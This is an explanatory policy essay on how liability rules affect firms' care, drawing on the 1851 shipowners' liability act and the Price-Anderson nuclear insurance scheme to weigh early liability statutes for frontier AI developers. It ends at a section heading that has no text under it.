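# Liability rules set before and after major accidents, and what they imply for frontier AI

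## How liability gives firms a reason to be careful

Liability law determines who pays when a company's product or operations injure people. A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, and the strength of that reason depends on the liability rule. In 1957, before any serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant, the US Congress limited what the industry would pay for one. For most other technologies, judges made the rules one injury case at a time, or legislatures acted after a disaster or a run of lawsuits. Lawmakers now face the same choice about when to set liability rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

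### Lawsuits, and the statutes that change them

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money. In the United States, it is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of its principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

The usual ground for a suit is negligence, which makes a party liable only if it took less care than a reasonable party would have. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury. This rule already applies to frontier developers. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. A liability statute for AI would therefore change an existing rule.

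Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and a bite from a neighbor's pet tiger. The neighbor pays in both cases, even after taking reasonable precautions, because the law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability rules make sellers and makers pay for harm from defective design, manufacture or warnings. Lawyers often call this liability strict because the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives manufacturing defects as the example of truly strict liability, while courts have drifted back toward asking whether the maker's choices were reasonable in design and warning cases. The difference matters to software makers because a fault that appears in every copy is usually a design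 fault.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. If the defendant's conduct was especially bad, the court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish and deter such conduct.

Legislatures can change any of these rules. A liability cap limits how much a firm can be made to pay for an accident. A liability shield bars some or all claims against a class of firms, and it is called a safe harbor if a firm must meet stated conditions to qualify. Under an indemnity, another party, often the government, promises to pay a firm's liabilities. Channeling places all liability for an accident on one party, so that its suppliers cannot be sued or do not pay. No-fault compensation pays injured people from a fund or an insurer without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

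Because tort law is mainly state law, a federal statute can also affect liability through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption can reach further than a statute's text suggests. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes a Supreme Court decision that blocked state claims over automobile safety even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover them. Congress can guard against such results with a savings clause, which leaves certain existing claims or laws in force, though much depends on its exact wording. One common type, according to a guide from Duke University (2022), provides that complying with the federal statute does not free a firm from liability under state law.

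### What a precaution is worth to the firm

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out economists' standard model of how these rules affect care. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. An accident does harm *h* and has probability *p(x)*, which falls as spending rises, though by less and less. The expected harm is *p(x)h*, so the total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care minimizes this total, which means a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

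Under strict liability the firm bears both the cost of care and the cost of any harm it causes, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society. Negligence leads to the same level of care if the court sets the standard of reasonable care there. The firm then pays for all the harm if it falls short of the standard and for none if it meets it. Taking more care than the standard requires would cost the firm money without reducing its liability, so it meets the standard exactly. Shavell credits Brown (1973) with the proof that both rules produce the right level of care.

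To see how a limit on liability affects a firm's decision, suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve the chance of an accident and so prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, which makes it worthwhile for society. Whether the firm buys it depends on how much of that $50 million the firm itself would otherwise have to pay.

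| Rule | Expected payments without the precaution | Expected payments with it | Saving to the firm | Does it spend $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, firm pays in full | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, firm can lose at most $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| Negligence, firm can lose at most $4 billion | $40 million | $0 | $40 million | Yes |
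| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

In the third row, negligence produces more care than strict liability even though it is the more lenient rule. Under strict liability, taking the precaution only lowers the firm's chance of paying, whereas under negligence it frees the firm from liability altogether. With these figures, strict liability gives the firm enough reason to take the precaution only if it has at least $6 billion to lose. Negligence is enough if the firm has at least $3 billion to lose, and below that neither rule is enough.

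Immunity removes the legal reason for care but not the other reasons. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, and Shavell shows that if they saw the risk of each firm's product perfectly, liability would add nothing to the firm's incentives. Bystanders can't put this pressure on a firm because they don't buy from it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes from the economic literature that liability plays a smaller role in accidents that hurt a firm's customers than in accidents that hurt outsiders. Immunity therefore reduces safety most where the likely victims are not the firm's customers.

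### When the harm is larger than the firm

The $4 billion limit in the example could be everything the firm owns. Economists and lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) analyzed this problem formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability as if the liability were $30,000, because the person cannot pay the rest. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

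Trout observes that a firm with considerable assets can still be judgment-proof, but only in a large catastrophe. Trout also reports strong evidence from environmental liability that the judgment-proof effect occurs in practice.

A statutory cap works the same way under strict liability. If the law limits payments to $4 billion, even a firm worth $50 billion saves only $20 million by taking the precaution, so it also declines. Shavell's survey finds that, in general, ceilings on damages under strict liability lead to too little care. Under negligence, damages can fall somewhat short of the harm and still induce proper care. One can therefore tell little from the size of a cap without also knowing which liability rule applies and what the available precautions cost.

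The shortfall also weakens the motive to insure. At a fair price, full cover for the $10 billion accident would cost $100 million a year without the precaution. A firm with $4 billion expects to lose only $40 million a year without insurance, so most of the premium would protect its victims. The law can require firms to insure, which is one of several remedies Shavell discusses. This improves care only if the insurer can observe what the firm does and price the policy accordingly. Otherwise, the firm is covered whatever it does and has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. A free government indemnity raises a similar problem. Even if it ensures that every victim is paid, it may give the firm about as little reason to be careful as immunity would.

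### Care, and how much of the activity to do

Care is how safely a firm runs its plant. The level of activity is how much it runs the plant, or whether it builds one at all. Negligence liability controls care much better than it controls the level of activity.

Suppose the plant in the example is worth $60 million a year before any spending on safety or accidents, and that this is its whole value to society. Even with the precaution, the plant causes $50 million of expected harm each year. Under negligence, the careful firm does not pay for that harm. It spends $30 million on the precaution, keeps the other $30 million and stays open, while society as a whole loses $20 million a year. Under full strict liability, the firm would face costs of $80 million against earnings of $60 million and would close the plant.

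If the firm is strictly liable but only up to its $4 billion limit, it skips the precaution, expects to pay $40 million a year, and keeps $20 million. Society loses $40 million. In a separate paper on minimum asset requirements, Shavell (2005) makes the general point that parties with too few assets engage in the harmful activity too often and lack the incentive to take the best care when they do.

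Much of the political argument over liability shields is about how much of an activity takes place. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) includes the argument that shields can encourage risky but socially desirable work, such as health care during an emergency. This argument is reasonable where a technology brings large benefits that its maker cannot charge for, because full liability might then lead to too little of it, but it does not justify less care. The same document also gives the opposing argument that shields can leave injured people without compensation and weaken the deterrent to carelessness. A legislature that wants more of an activity could subsidize it without weakening the incentive for care.

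### Where the assumptions give way

The table generously assumes that courts judge care correctly, that every victim sues and recovers damages, and that the firm knows the odds of an accident and acts on them.

Victims often do not sue, either because they cannot tell who hurt them or because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. If victims of the $10 billion accident recovered only half the time, the precaution would save even a fully solvent firm only $25 million under strict liability, which is less than the precaution costs. Shavell finds the best economic case for punitive damages in this problem. If injurers pay in only a fraction *q* of cases, multiplying damages by 1/*q* restores the incentive, so a firm that escapes liability half the time should pay double when caught. The case is much weaker for an accident that nobody could overlook, because punitive damages on top of full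 compensation would then lead firms to take excessive precautions, at least under strict liability.

Courts also make mistakes when they judge care. When firms cannot predict how a court will judge them, they tend to do more than the standard requires, to be safe, but if they know the standard is too low, they do only what it requires. Another weakness of negligence is that a court can demand only the precautions it can observe and evaluate. Strict liability is easier for a court to apply, because the court has to measure the harm but need not work out what the firm should have done.

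This difficulty may be acute for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* describes cases in which a system's complexity hides the evidence of carelessness, so the plaintiff cannot prove negligence even when it seems that someone must have been at fault. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim use the failure itself as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan still considers tort liability inadequate for frontier AI, and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He calls for regulation in advance.

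The need to prove causation can also remove the incentive to be careful. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a firm expects the probability that it caused a given harm to always be below 50%, liability gives it no reason to reduce its risk. The liability system is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

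### Timing and content

Liability rules can arise in three ways. A legislature can pass a liability law before the first serious accident of the kind it governs (a pre-incident statute), or in response to an accident or a wave of lawsuits (a post-incident statute). Courts can also establish a rule by deciding a case about harm that has already happened (a post-incident precedent).

Precedents can be slow to appear. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and almost none of these give later courts a ruling to follow. A settlement still costs the defendant money, so it can give firms a reason to be careful without setting a precedent, but other firms learn less from it about what the law requires.

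A rule made after an accident can affect how careful firms were beforehand only through what they expected the rule to be. A solvent firm that sees an even chance of strict liability and immunity will value the precaution's $50 million saving at $25 million and decline to take the precaution. A statute passed before an accident can remove that uncertainty, but whether it makes firms more careful depends on its terms, because a firm certain of immunity has less reason to take care than one that only hopes for it.

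The timing of a liability rule therefore has to be considered separately from its content. A rule may narrow liability (as caps and shields do), widen it (for instance, by replacing negligence with strict liability), or redirect it to another payer. Each kind of rule can come early or late. An early statute redirected liability in 1976, when Congress barred people injured by the new swine flu vaccine from suing its manufacturers and made the federal government the defendant, with a right to recover its costs from responsible firms in some circumstances. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the liability of airlines and others and set up a compensation fund, so this late statute partly narrowed liability and partly redirected it. Judges widened liability after the fact when they developed strict product liability in the middle of the twentieth century, but a legislature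 could impose strict liability on a technology before it has hurt anyone. If firms turn out to be careless under an early cap, the cause may be the cap rather than its timing.

Some standard examples of early protection are also not early in the sense used here. Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post, became law in 1996, while the industry was young, but Congress was reacting to a court ruling against an online service. The 1986 act that set up a compensation program for vaccine injuries followed a wave of lawsuits. Ball recounts that vaccine makers were among the many businesses at the time struggling to afford liability insurance or to find any.

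## How industries win liability rules before an accident

Before an accident, nobody knows who its victims will be, so the people who would gain most from a strict liability rule do not organize or hire lobbyists. The industry's firms already exist, and they understand the technology better than most legislators do.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can win even when a larger one has more at stake. Suppose a liability cap saves five firms $100 million a year and exposes ten million people to uncompensated risks valued at $20 a year per person. The public loses twice what the industry gains. But each firm has $20 million a year to gain from lobbying, while each member of the public has only $20 at stake and would benefit from other people's lobbying anyway.

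*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) describes a similar imbalance in the courts. "Repeat players", such as insurance companies, are involved in many similar lawsuits, while "one-shotters", such as accident victims, may be involved in only one. A repeat player has reason to spend money on shaping a rule because the rule will apply to it again. It can lobby, settle cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent, and fight those likely to set a favorable one. A victim has little reason to turn down a good settlement for the sake of later victims. The industry therefore still has an advantage when liability is left to the courts.

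Galanter called these ideas speculative, and *A Classic at 25* (1999) objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important in litigation. That objection doesn't apply to Olson's point about lobbying. Future victims also have some allies, because lawyers who represent injured people are repeat players too.

An accident creates identifiable victims with a common cause. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Such events can also lead interest groups to mobilize, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. An industry may then have to publicly defend a rule it won quietly, though it does not necessarily lose.

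### The arguments firms make

The oldest argument for limiting liability is that firms will otherwise leave the market. British shipowners told Parliament in the 1730s that without relief "trade and navigation will be greatly discouraged", according to *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability*. Parliament limited their liability for theft by the crew in 1734. The nuclear industry made a similar threat in the 1950s, and some vaccine makers did leave in the 1980s. Legislators find such threats hard to judge because they cannot see what a firm would do if it were refused relief, so actual departures are better evidence than predictions.

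Firms also argue that insurers will not cover the risk. This may well be true, but the right response depends on why. If insurers lack data, the problem may fade with experience, and temporary help could be enough. If the expected losses exceed what the business can earn, the activity may do society more harm than good.

Third, industries claim that foreign competitors enjoy more lenient rules. In shipping, this argument helped liability limits spread from country to country. France had one by 1681, Rotterdam by 1721 and Britain by 1734. Once most maritime nations had limits, the United States could cite their limits as a reason to adopt its own, and defenders of the American limit now cite them as a reason to keep it.

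Within the United States, firms complain about the cost of complying with different state laws. The cost is real, but a strict national rule would remove it as well as a lenient one would. Industry groups can also make state laws uniform by circulating model bills, which are draft laws for legislators in many states to introduce. Copying laws gives an advantage to whoever writes the first text, and it is an old practice. Massachusetts took its 1818 shipowner law largely from the British one, and Maine copied the Massachusetts law in 1831.

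Firms may also offer to disclose information in return for protection from liability. Illinois SB 3444, a bill on frontier AI, is a current example. The value of such an offer depends on what the firm would have published anyway and on whether anyone can act on what it discloses.

### The shipowners' act of 1851

In 1840 the steamer *Lexington* burned on Long Island Sound, taking with it $18,000 in gold, silver and coin (Crowe 1979, *Kinds of Losses Subject to Limitation*). The U.S. Supreme Court held the owners liable in 1848, and Congress responded in 1851 with a liability cap. In *The Main v. Williams* (1894), the Court attributed the law to shipowners' "uneasiness" about the 1848 ruling and to a wish to put American shipping on an equal footing with its foreign rivals.

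The U.S. law *An Act to limit the Liability of Ship-Owners, and for other Purposes* caps an owner's liability at the value of the owner's interest in the ship plus its "freight then pending" (the earnings from the voyage). Courts value the ship after the accident, so an owner whose ship sinks may owe very little. A later provision sets a minimum of $420 per ton of the ship's size for injury and death claims.

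The cap applies only if the accident happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge". The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) explains that the owner has to prove this, and that courts generally expect owners to choose a competent crew and repair any defects that reasonable diligence would reveal. The owner of the cargo ship that destroyed the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people, was denied the cap because some of the crew held invalid licenses and the owner had an unwritten policy of disobeying certain regulations. The owner of a fishing vessel that hit an oil platform received it, although the owner had no protocol for using the anti-collision alarm. The act thus keeps owners fully liable for serious management failures but gives them less reason to go beyond basic diligence in preventing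 crew mistakes.

The act was a response to a lawsuit over lost cargo, so it came after one incident but before the disasters that later made it famous. The *Titanic*'s owner used it and settled with families for $664,000, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). In 2024 the container ship *Dali* brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six workers, and its owner asked a court to cap its liability under the act at about $43 million.

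### The case for settling liability early

Investors in a plant that will run for decades must commit their money long before a court rules on its first accident. If a statute sets who will pay and how much, they can compare the cost with the expected return. An insurer that knows its largest possible loss can set a premium and hold reserves against it. Without that knowledge, it may charge heavily for the uncertainty or refuse cover.

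Victims can also gain if the firm would otherwise be judgment-proof. If an accident did $10 billion of harm, the victims of a firm worth $1 billion would collect more under a $4 billion cap than under unlimited liability, provided the law also required the firm to carry $4 billion of insurance. A statute can require that insurance or set up a compensation fund in advance, whereas a court ruling after the accident can only divide whatever the firm has left.

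A legislature can also require tests, incident reports and safety plans before anyone is hurt, and firms may accept these requirements more readily while they still want something in return. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that early policy choices shape long-term outcomes and that the opportunity to set up effective AI governance may not last. It adds that when governance is unclear, oversight often falls to the courts.

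These are strong reasons to set liability rules early, but most of them do not require narrower liability. A statute that imposed strict liability and compulsory insurance would also give investors a known rule and victims an assured payment. The best argument for a cap is that insurers need a limit on their losses, but a policy can limit what the insurer pays without limiting what the firm owes.

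*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of law that provide different degrees of certainty in advance. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while courts supply much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, afterward. Rules usually take more work to write, but people can more easily find out what a rule requires, so their behavior is more likely to reflect it. That favors rules for situations that recur often and standards for those that are rare or varied. Major accidents are rare, but the decisions that lead to them, such as how often to inspect a valve, may be routine enough to suit rules.

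A legislature can enact either a rule or a standard early, and the 1851 act contains both. Its formula for the cap is a rule, while "privity or knowledge" is a standard that courts still describe as "somewhat elusive". A cap makes a firm's maximum loss certain, but it doesn't specify which precautions to take.

### What lawmakers know, and what they can still change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the main difficulty with early rules in 1980. Society can control a technology while it is young but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are clear, control is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car, which would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could then foresee its effects on air quality. *If Innovation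 in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI, warning that people may recognize the consequences only after significant harm.

The dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology can cause harm in familiar ways, and regulators have often managed such risks well. They have had more trouble with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities, such as those of general-purpose AI.

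Collingridge's argument is a stronger objection to early caps than to early strict liability. Legislators cannot set a cap well without some idea of how large the harm could be and what precautions would cost, whereas strict liability does not require them to predict what will go wrong.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the other half of the dilemma, in which groups with an interest in a technology's continued use form around it and obstruct later control. A liability cap can also create groups that obstruct its repeal. Insurers write marine policies on the assumption that vessel owners can limit their liability, and one commentator whom the Congressional Research Service cites argues that repeal would substantially raise premiums. Repeal needs a majority in both houses of Congress, so the cap's defenders can keep it by blocking repeal in either one.

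In 2010 the House passed a bill to repeal the core of the 1851 act, but the Senate sent it to committee and took no further action. *Key Bridge Collapse Shipowner Could Legally Skirt Liability* (2024), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, attributes this to lobbying by oil and shipping interests, including the company that later chartered the *Dali*. After a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people in 2019, Congress excluded certain small passenger vessels from the liability cap but otherwise left it in place.

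The original reasons for the act have weakened. Courts have noted that it predates modern insurance and the corporation's rise as the standard form of business. The act was meant to help American shipping, but foreign owners and their insurers are now among its main beneficiaries, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Bill Would Make Shipowner Pay More for Destruction of Key Bridge*. Even so, the act now covers canal boats, barges and river vessels, which the 1851 text excluded.

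An early law that widens liability may be easier to undo than one that limits it, because the firms facing the added liability are organized and want the law changed. If so, early mistakes that favor an industry will tend to last longer than those that burden it.

### Expiry dates as a remedy

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the advantage of delay, because the industry has to win a vote to keep its protection. It also fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily.

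When major accidents are rare, a legislature has trouble learning whether a liability cap makes plants less careful before the law comes up for renewal. If a plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year, a ten-year law covering only that plant has about a 90% chance of expiring without one. With 20 such plants operating independently, the chance of no accident falls to about 13%. A legislature that sees no accident at a single plant has therefore learned very little about the cap's effect. At renewal, the firms would still be organized and the potential victims still unidentified. Congress put an expiry date in the 1957 nuclear liability law and has renewed the law repeatedly.

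A sunset clause works better if the law also requires firms to report near misses and safety spending, so that legislators have evidence to judge before a disaster. The law must also state what happens to equipment already in use when the cap expires. If that equipment stays protected for life, expiry affects only new equipment. If it loses protection, investors never had the long-term certainty that was supposed to justify the cap. Croy makes the broader point that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying without some ability to predict the mistakes it would correct. A sunset clause is still a sensible condition for an early cap, but it cannot make up for a bad cap.

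### What the public receives in exchange

Political scientists call it capture when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. An industry's support for a law does not prove capture, because a fair bargain would also attract support. A better test is to list what the firms gained and what the public gained that it would not otherwise have had. A fair bargain might give victims faster or more certain payment, or impose safety duties that firms would not have accepted voluntarily.

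The 1851 act does poorly on this test. It did not require shipowners to carry insurance or take any new precaution. Its disclosure duties fell on their customers, who had to declare the value of any gold or jewels they shipped and faced a $1,000 penalty for shipping gunpowder without written notice. Victims could still sue the captain and crew, who would rarely have had the money to pay for a lost ship or cargo.

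The public was supposed to benefit from more shipping. In an early opinion reproduced by OpenJurist, the Supreme Court said the act was meant to promote shipbuilding and encourage people to engage in navigation. That may have been a real benefit, but Congress could have subsidized shipping instead. Merchants could at least protect themselves somewhat, because the act let them negotiate different liability terms with the shipowner. People on another ship or working on a bridge had no contract with the shipowner in which to negotiate such terms.

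The act gives claimants an orderly process by bringing all claims into one court and dividing the available money in proportion to the losses. That process can be slow. *The Bridge is Falling*, a law review blog post, notes that the *Dali* case was still open in August 2025, more than 16 months after the collapse. The post proposes a larger pool of money for victims, funded by shipowners and their insurers.

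## Capped liability and pooled insurance in nuclear power

Until 1954 the US government owned the country's nuclear facilities and bore their risks. The Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private companies to build and run reactors under license. At the hearings on the bill, Francis McCune, who managed General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress that companies would not be able to buy enough insurance. He proposed that they buy as much as the market offered and that the government provide cover above that.

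### The bargain of 1957

Two years later companies had committed more than $150 million to five atomic power plants but were not building any of them, Time magazine reported. McCune told Congress that liability was now the industry's "gravest problem". Insurers had no accident record to base prices on, so they formed pools in which each took a small share of the risk. Together the pools could offer $60 million of cover.

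Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for a study of what a serious reactor accident might do. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the resulting 1957 report, WASH-740. In the report's worst case, a reactor lost its coolant, the emergency cooling and containment both failed, and the release killed 3,400 people and caused $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds an estimate of 43,000 injuries. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, polled experts and put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

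The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957, before any accident at a US commercial reactor. Operators had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond that. *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021), which contains a draft report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the present regulator, gives the value of the $560 million limit as about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. The limit was only 8% of the worst-case property damage estimate that Congress had, because Congress set it at the amount insurers would sell plus a round sum of federal money.

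The probability of a major accident remained unknown. In 1964 the committee asked for an update, which the commission did not publish. Its damage estimates were higher because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal gives them as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage. A contractor with little operating data could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. For an accident doing $17 billion of damage, that rate implies an expected loss of $34 million per reactor per year, whereas a rate of once in a million years implies $17,000. A precaution that prevented such accidents for $1 million a year would be worth the money only at the higher rate.

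### How a claim works today

In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal money with the industry's own by adding a retrospective premium, which reactor owners pay only if an accident at any reactor exhausts the first layer of insurance. By November 1982 there were enough reactors for the insurance and premiums to cover the whole $560 million, which ended the federal indemnity for large operating reactors. The cap has since risen with the industry's fund. The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

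| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | American Nuclear Insurers, the industry's insurance pool | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, in equal shares | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides more | No set amount |

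If an accident at one reactor did $10 billion of harm to the public, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors, including the damaged one, would split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. They would owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the money would take more than four years to arrive. Once payments pass 15% of the fund, a federal court has to approve a plan for distributing the rest. The plan can reserve money for people whose illnesses appear later.

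If the harm exceeded $16.3 billion, victims would depend on Congress for further compensation. The act commits Congress to considering further relief and sets a procedure, but it does not identify a source of money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply separately to each reactor.

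Victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. The act places the duty to pay on the reactor's operator, whose cover extends to anyone else who may be legally responsible, including the firms that designed the plant or supplied its parts. A company that sells a faulty valve therefore pays the public nothing. Its main financial reason to take care is that the operator can make demands of it by contract or buy elsewhere.

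The original act left victims to prove their cases under state law, and many states did not apply strict liability to nuclear accidents. Congress addressed this in 1966 with a "waiver of defenses". If the regulator declares a severe release to be an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator can no longer argue that it was careful. Claimants have to show only their injury, its cost, and that radioactive material from the plant caused it. The last requirement can still defeat a claim, because a person who develops cancer decades later may be unable to prove what caused it. Congress widened the grounds for liability in the same statute that capped the amount, 13 years before the country's first major commercial reactor accident.

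In 2021, the NRC recommended that Congress extend the act by ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it by 40 years in 2024, to the end of 2065. If the act expired, only new plants would be affected, because reactors already covered keep their cover for as long as they operate.

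The long extension matters most for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer, and their total liability is still capped at $560 million, the 1957 figure unadjusted for inflation. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need a single policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay any damages above that, up to the cap.

### The Supreme Court's defense of the cap

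In 1973 two local organizations and 40 people living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina sued the utility Duke Power and the federal regulator. They argued that the cap unconstitutionally took away their right to full compensation. A trial judge agreed, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that victims received nothing in exchange for it, and that it tended to "encourage irresponsibility" about safety.

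To bring the case, the residents had to show that the act was harming them. They did so by persuading the judge that Duke Power would probably not finish its plants without the cap. This was also the industry's main argument for the cap, and much of the evidence came from testimony that industry executives had given Congress in favor of the act.

The Supreme Court reversed the judge's decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which the Court would strike down only if Congress had acted irrationally. He reasoned that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but that an accident with damages above this cap was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to respond if one happened. He also found that an assured fund and the waiver of defenses gave victims a fair substitute for suing a utility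 that might have run out of money.

Burger gave two answers to the finding about safety. He said that the cap did not weaken the licensing process, and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest financial loss in an accident, so the risk of bankruptcy was "no small incentive" to be careful. Both points are reasonable, but the Court was deciding whether Congress could rationally have passed the act, and it did not measure how operators behaved under it.

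### Three Mile Island

Nine months after the ruling, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unused money, which brought back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

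Disputed claims took much longer to resolve. The insurance pools settled a class action over residents' economic losses, but the last of the litigation did not end until 2003. The regulator had decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the waiver of defenses did not apply.

The pools paid about $71 million in total, which Hanson divides into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses. That is 69 cents of expenses for each dollar of compensation, somewhat less than the dollar or more that Shavell cites for the liability system in general, although the figure may leave out what claimants paid their own lawyers. The draft report in Hanson also states that the accident caused no detectable health effects. Private insurance of $140 million was available, so the claims never reached the second layer. Three Mile Island therefore showed that the first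 layer could pay simple claims quickly, but no accident has yet tested the retrospective premium, the cap or Congress's promise.

The accident supports Burger's point about the utility's own losses. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid on the public's claims, and took about 12 years. The NRC responded by requiring operators to carry property insurance for such cleanups, now at least $1.06 billion per site. The insurance makes it more likely that a damaged plant will be made safe, but it moves much of the loss that Burger's argument relies on from the operator to an insurer.

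### What the cap does to the incentive for care

The precaution in the earlier worked example halved a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. It would save a solvent firm with unlimited liability $50 million a year. Under the present nuclear system, the owner of a single reactor would pay a $100 million share after the accident, so the precaution would save it only $500,000 a year, apart from any change in its insurance premium. Most of the lost incentive comes from pooling, and none comes from the cap, because $10 billion is below it.

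However, full liability might have worked less well than the example suggests, because firms act on their own estimates of the risk. Around 1970, General Electric estimated the chance that one of its reactors would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission accused the company of using "fake probabilities". A firm that believed General Electric's estimate would see no reason to spend money on prevention, however much it might owe after an accident. Yet the industry would not build reactors without a cap, perhaps because its executives and lenders trusted the calculations less than its engineers did.

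In the 1950s the regulator licensed reactors without settled safety standards and judged each design separately. According to Wellock, a government study published in 1975 identified key weaknesses that later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Licensing can make up for weak liability only if regulators act on the weaknesses they know about.

The act probably affected the number of reactors more than the care taken at each one. If the executives' testimony was sincere, there would have been far fewer privately owned reactors without the act. Whether the additional reactors made the public less safe overall depends partly on what would have been built instead, since coal plants also harmed people nearby and their owners rarely paid for it.

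### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to buy insurance for losses above it. One way to estimate the subsidy's value is to multiply the damage above the cap by the chance of an accident that large. Hanson gives a range of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion for the off-site costs of the most severe accidents, based on operators' own risk studies. The highest figure exceeds today's cap by about $40 billion. For an accident that large, the subsidy is worth about $40,000 per reactor per year if the annual chance per reactor is one in a million, and about $4 million if it is one in 10,000.

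Another method infers the odds of very large losses from what insurers charge to cover smaller ones. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used it to estimate about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules adopted in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was only $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. All these figures depend on guesses about accidents that are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency.

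Even if the lowest estimate is right, the effect on incentives could be large. The estimates measure what the industry as a whole avoids paying, while an operator deciding on a precaution cares about its own share. When damage is below the cap, the industry pays for all of it, so the subsidy is zero, but the operator that caused the accident pays only a small part.

### Do operators police one another?

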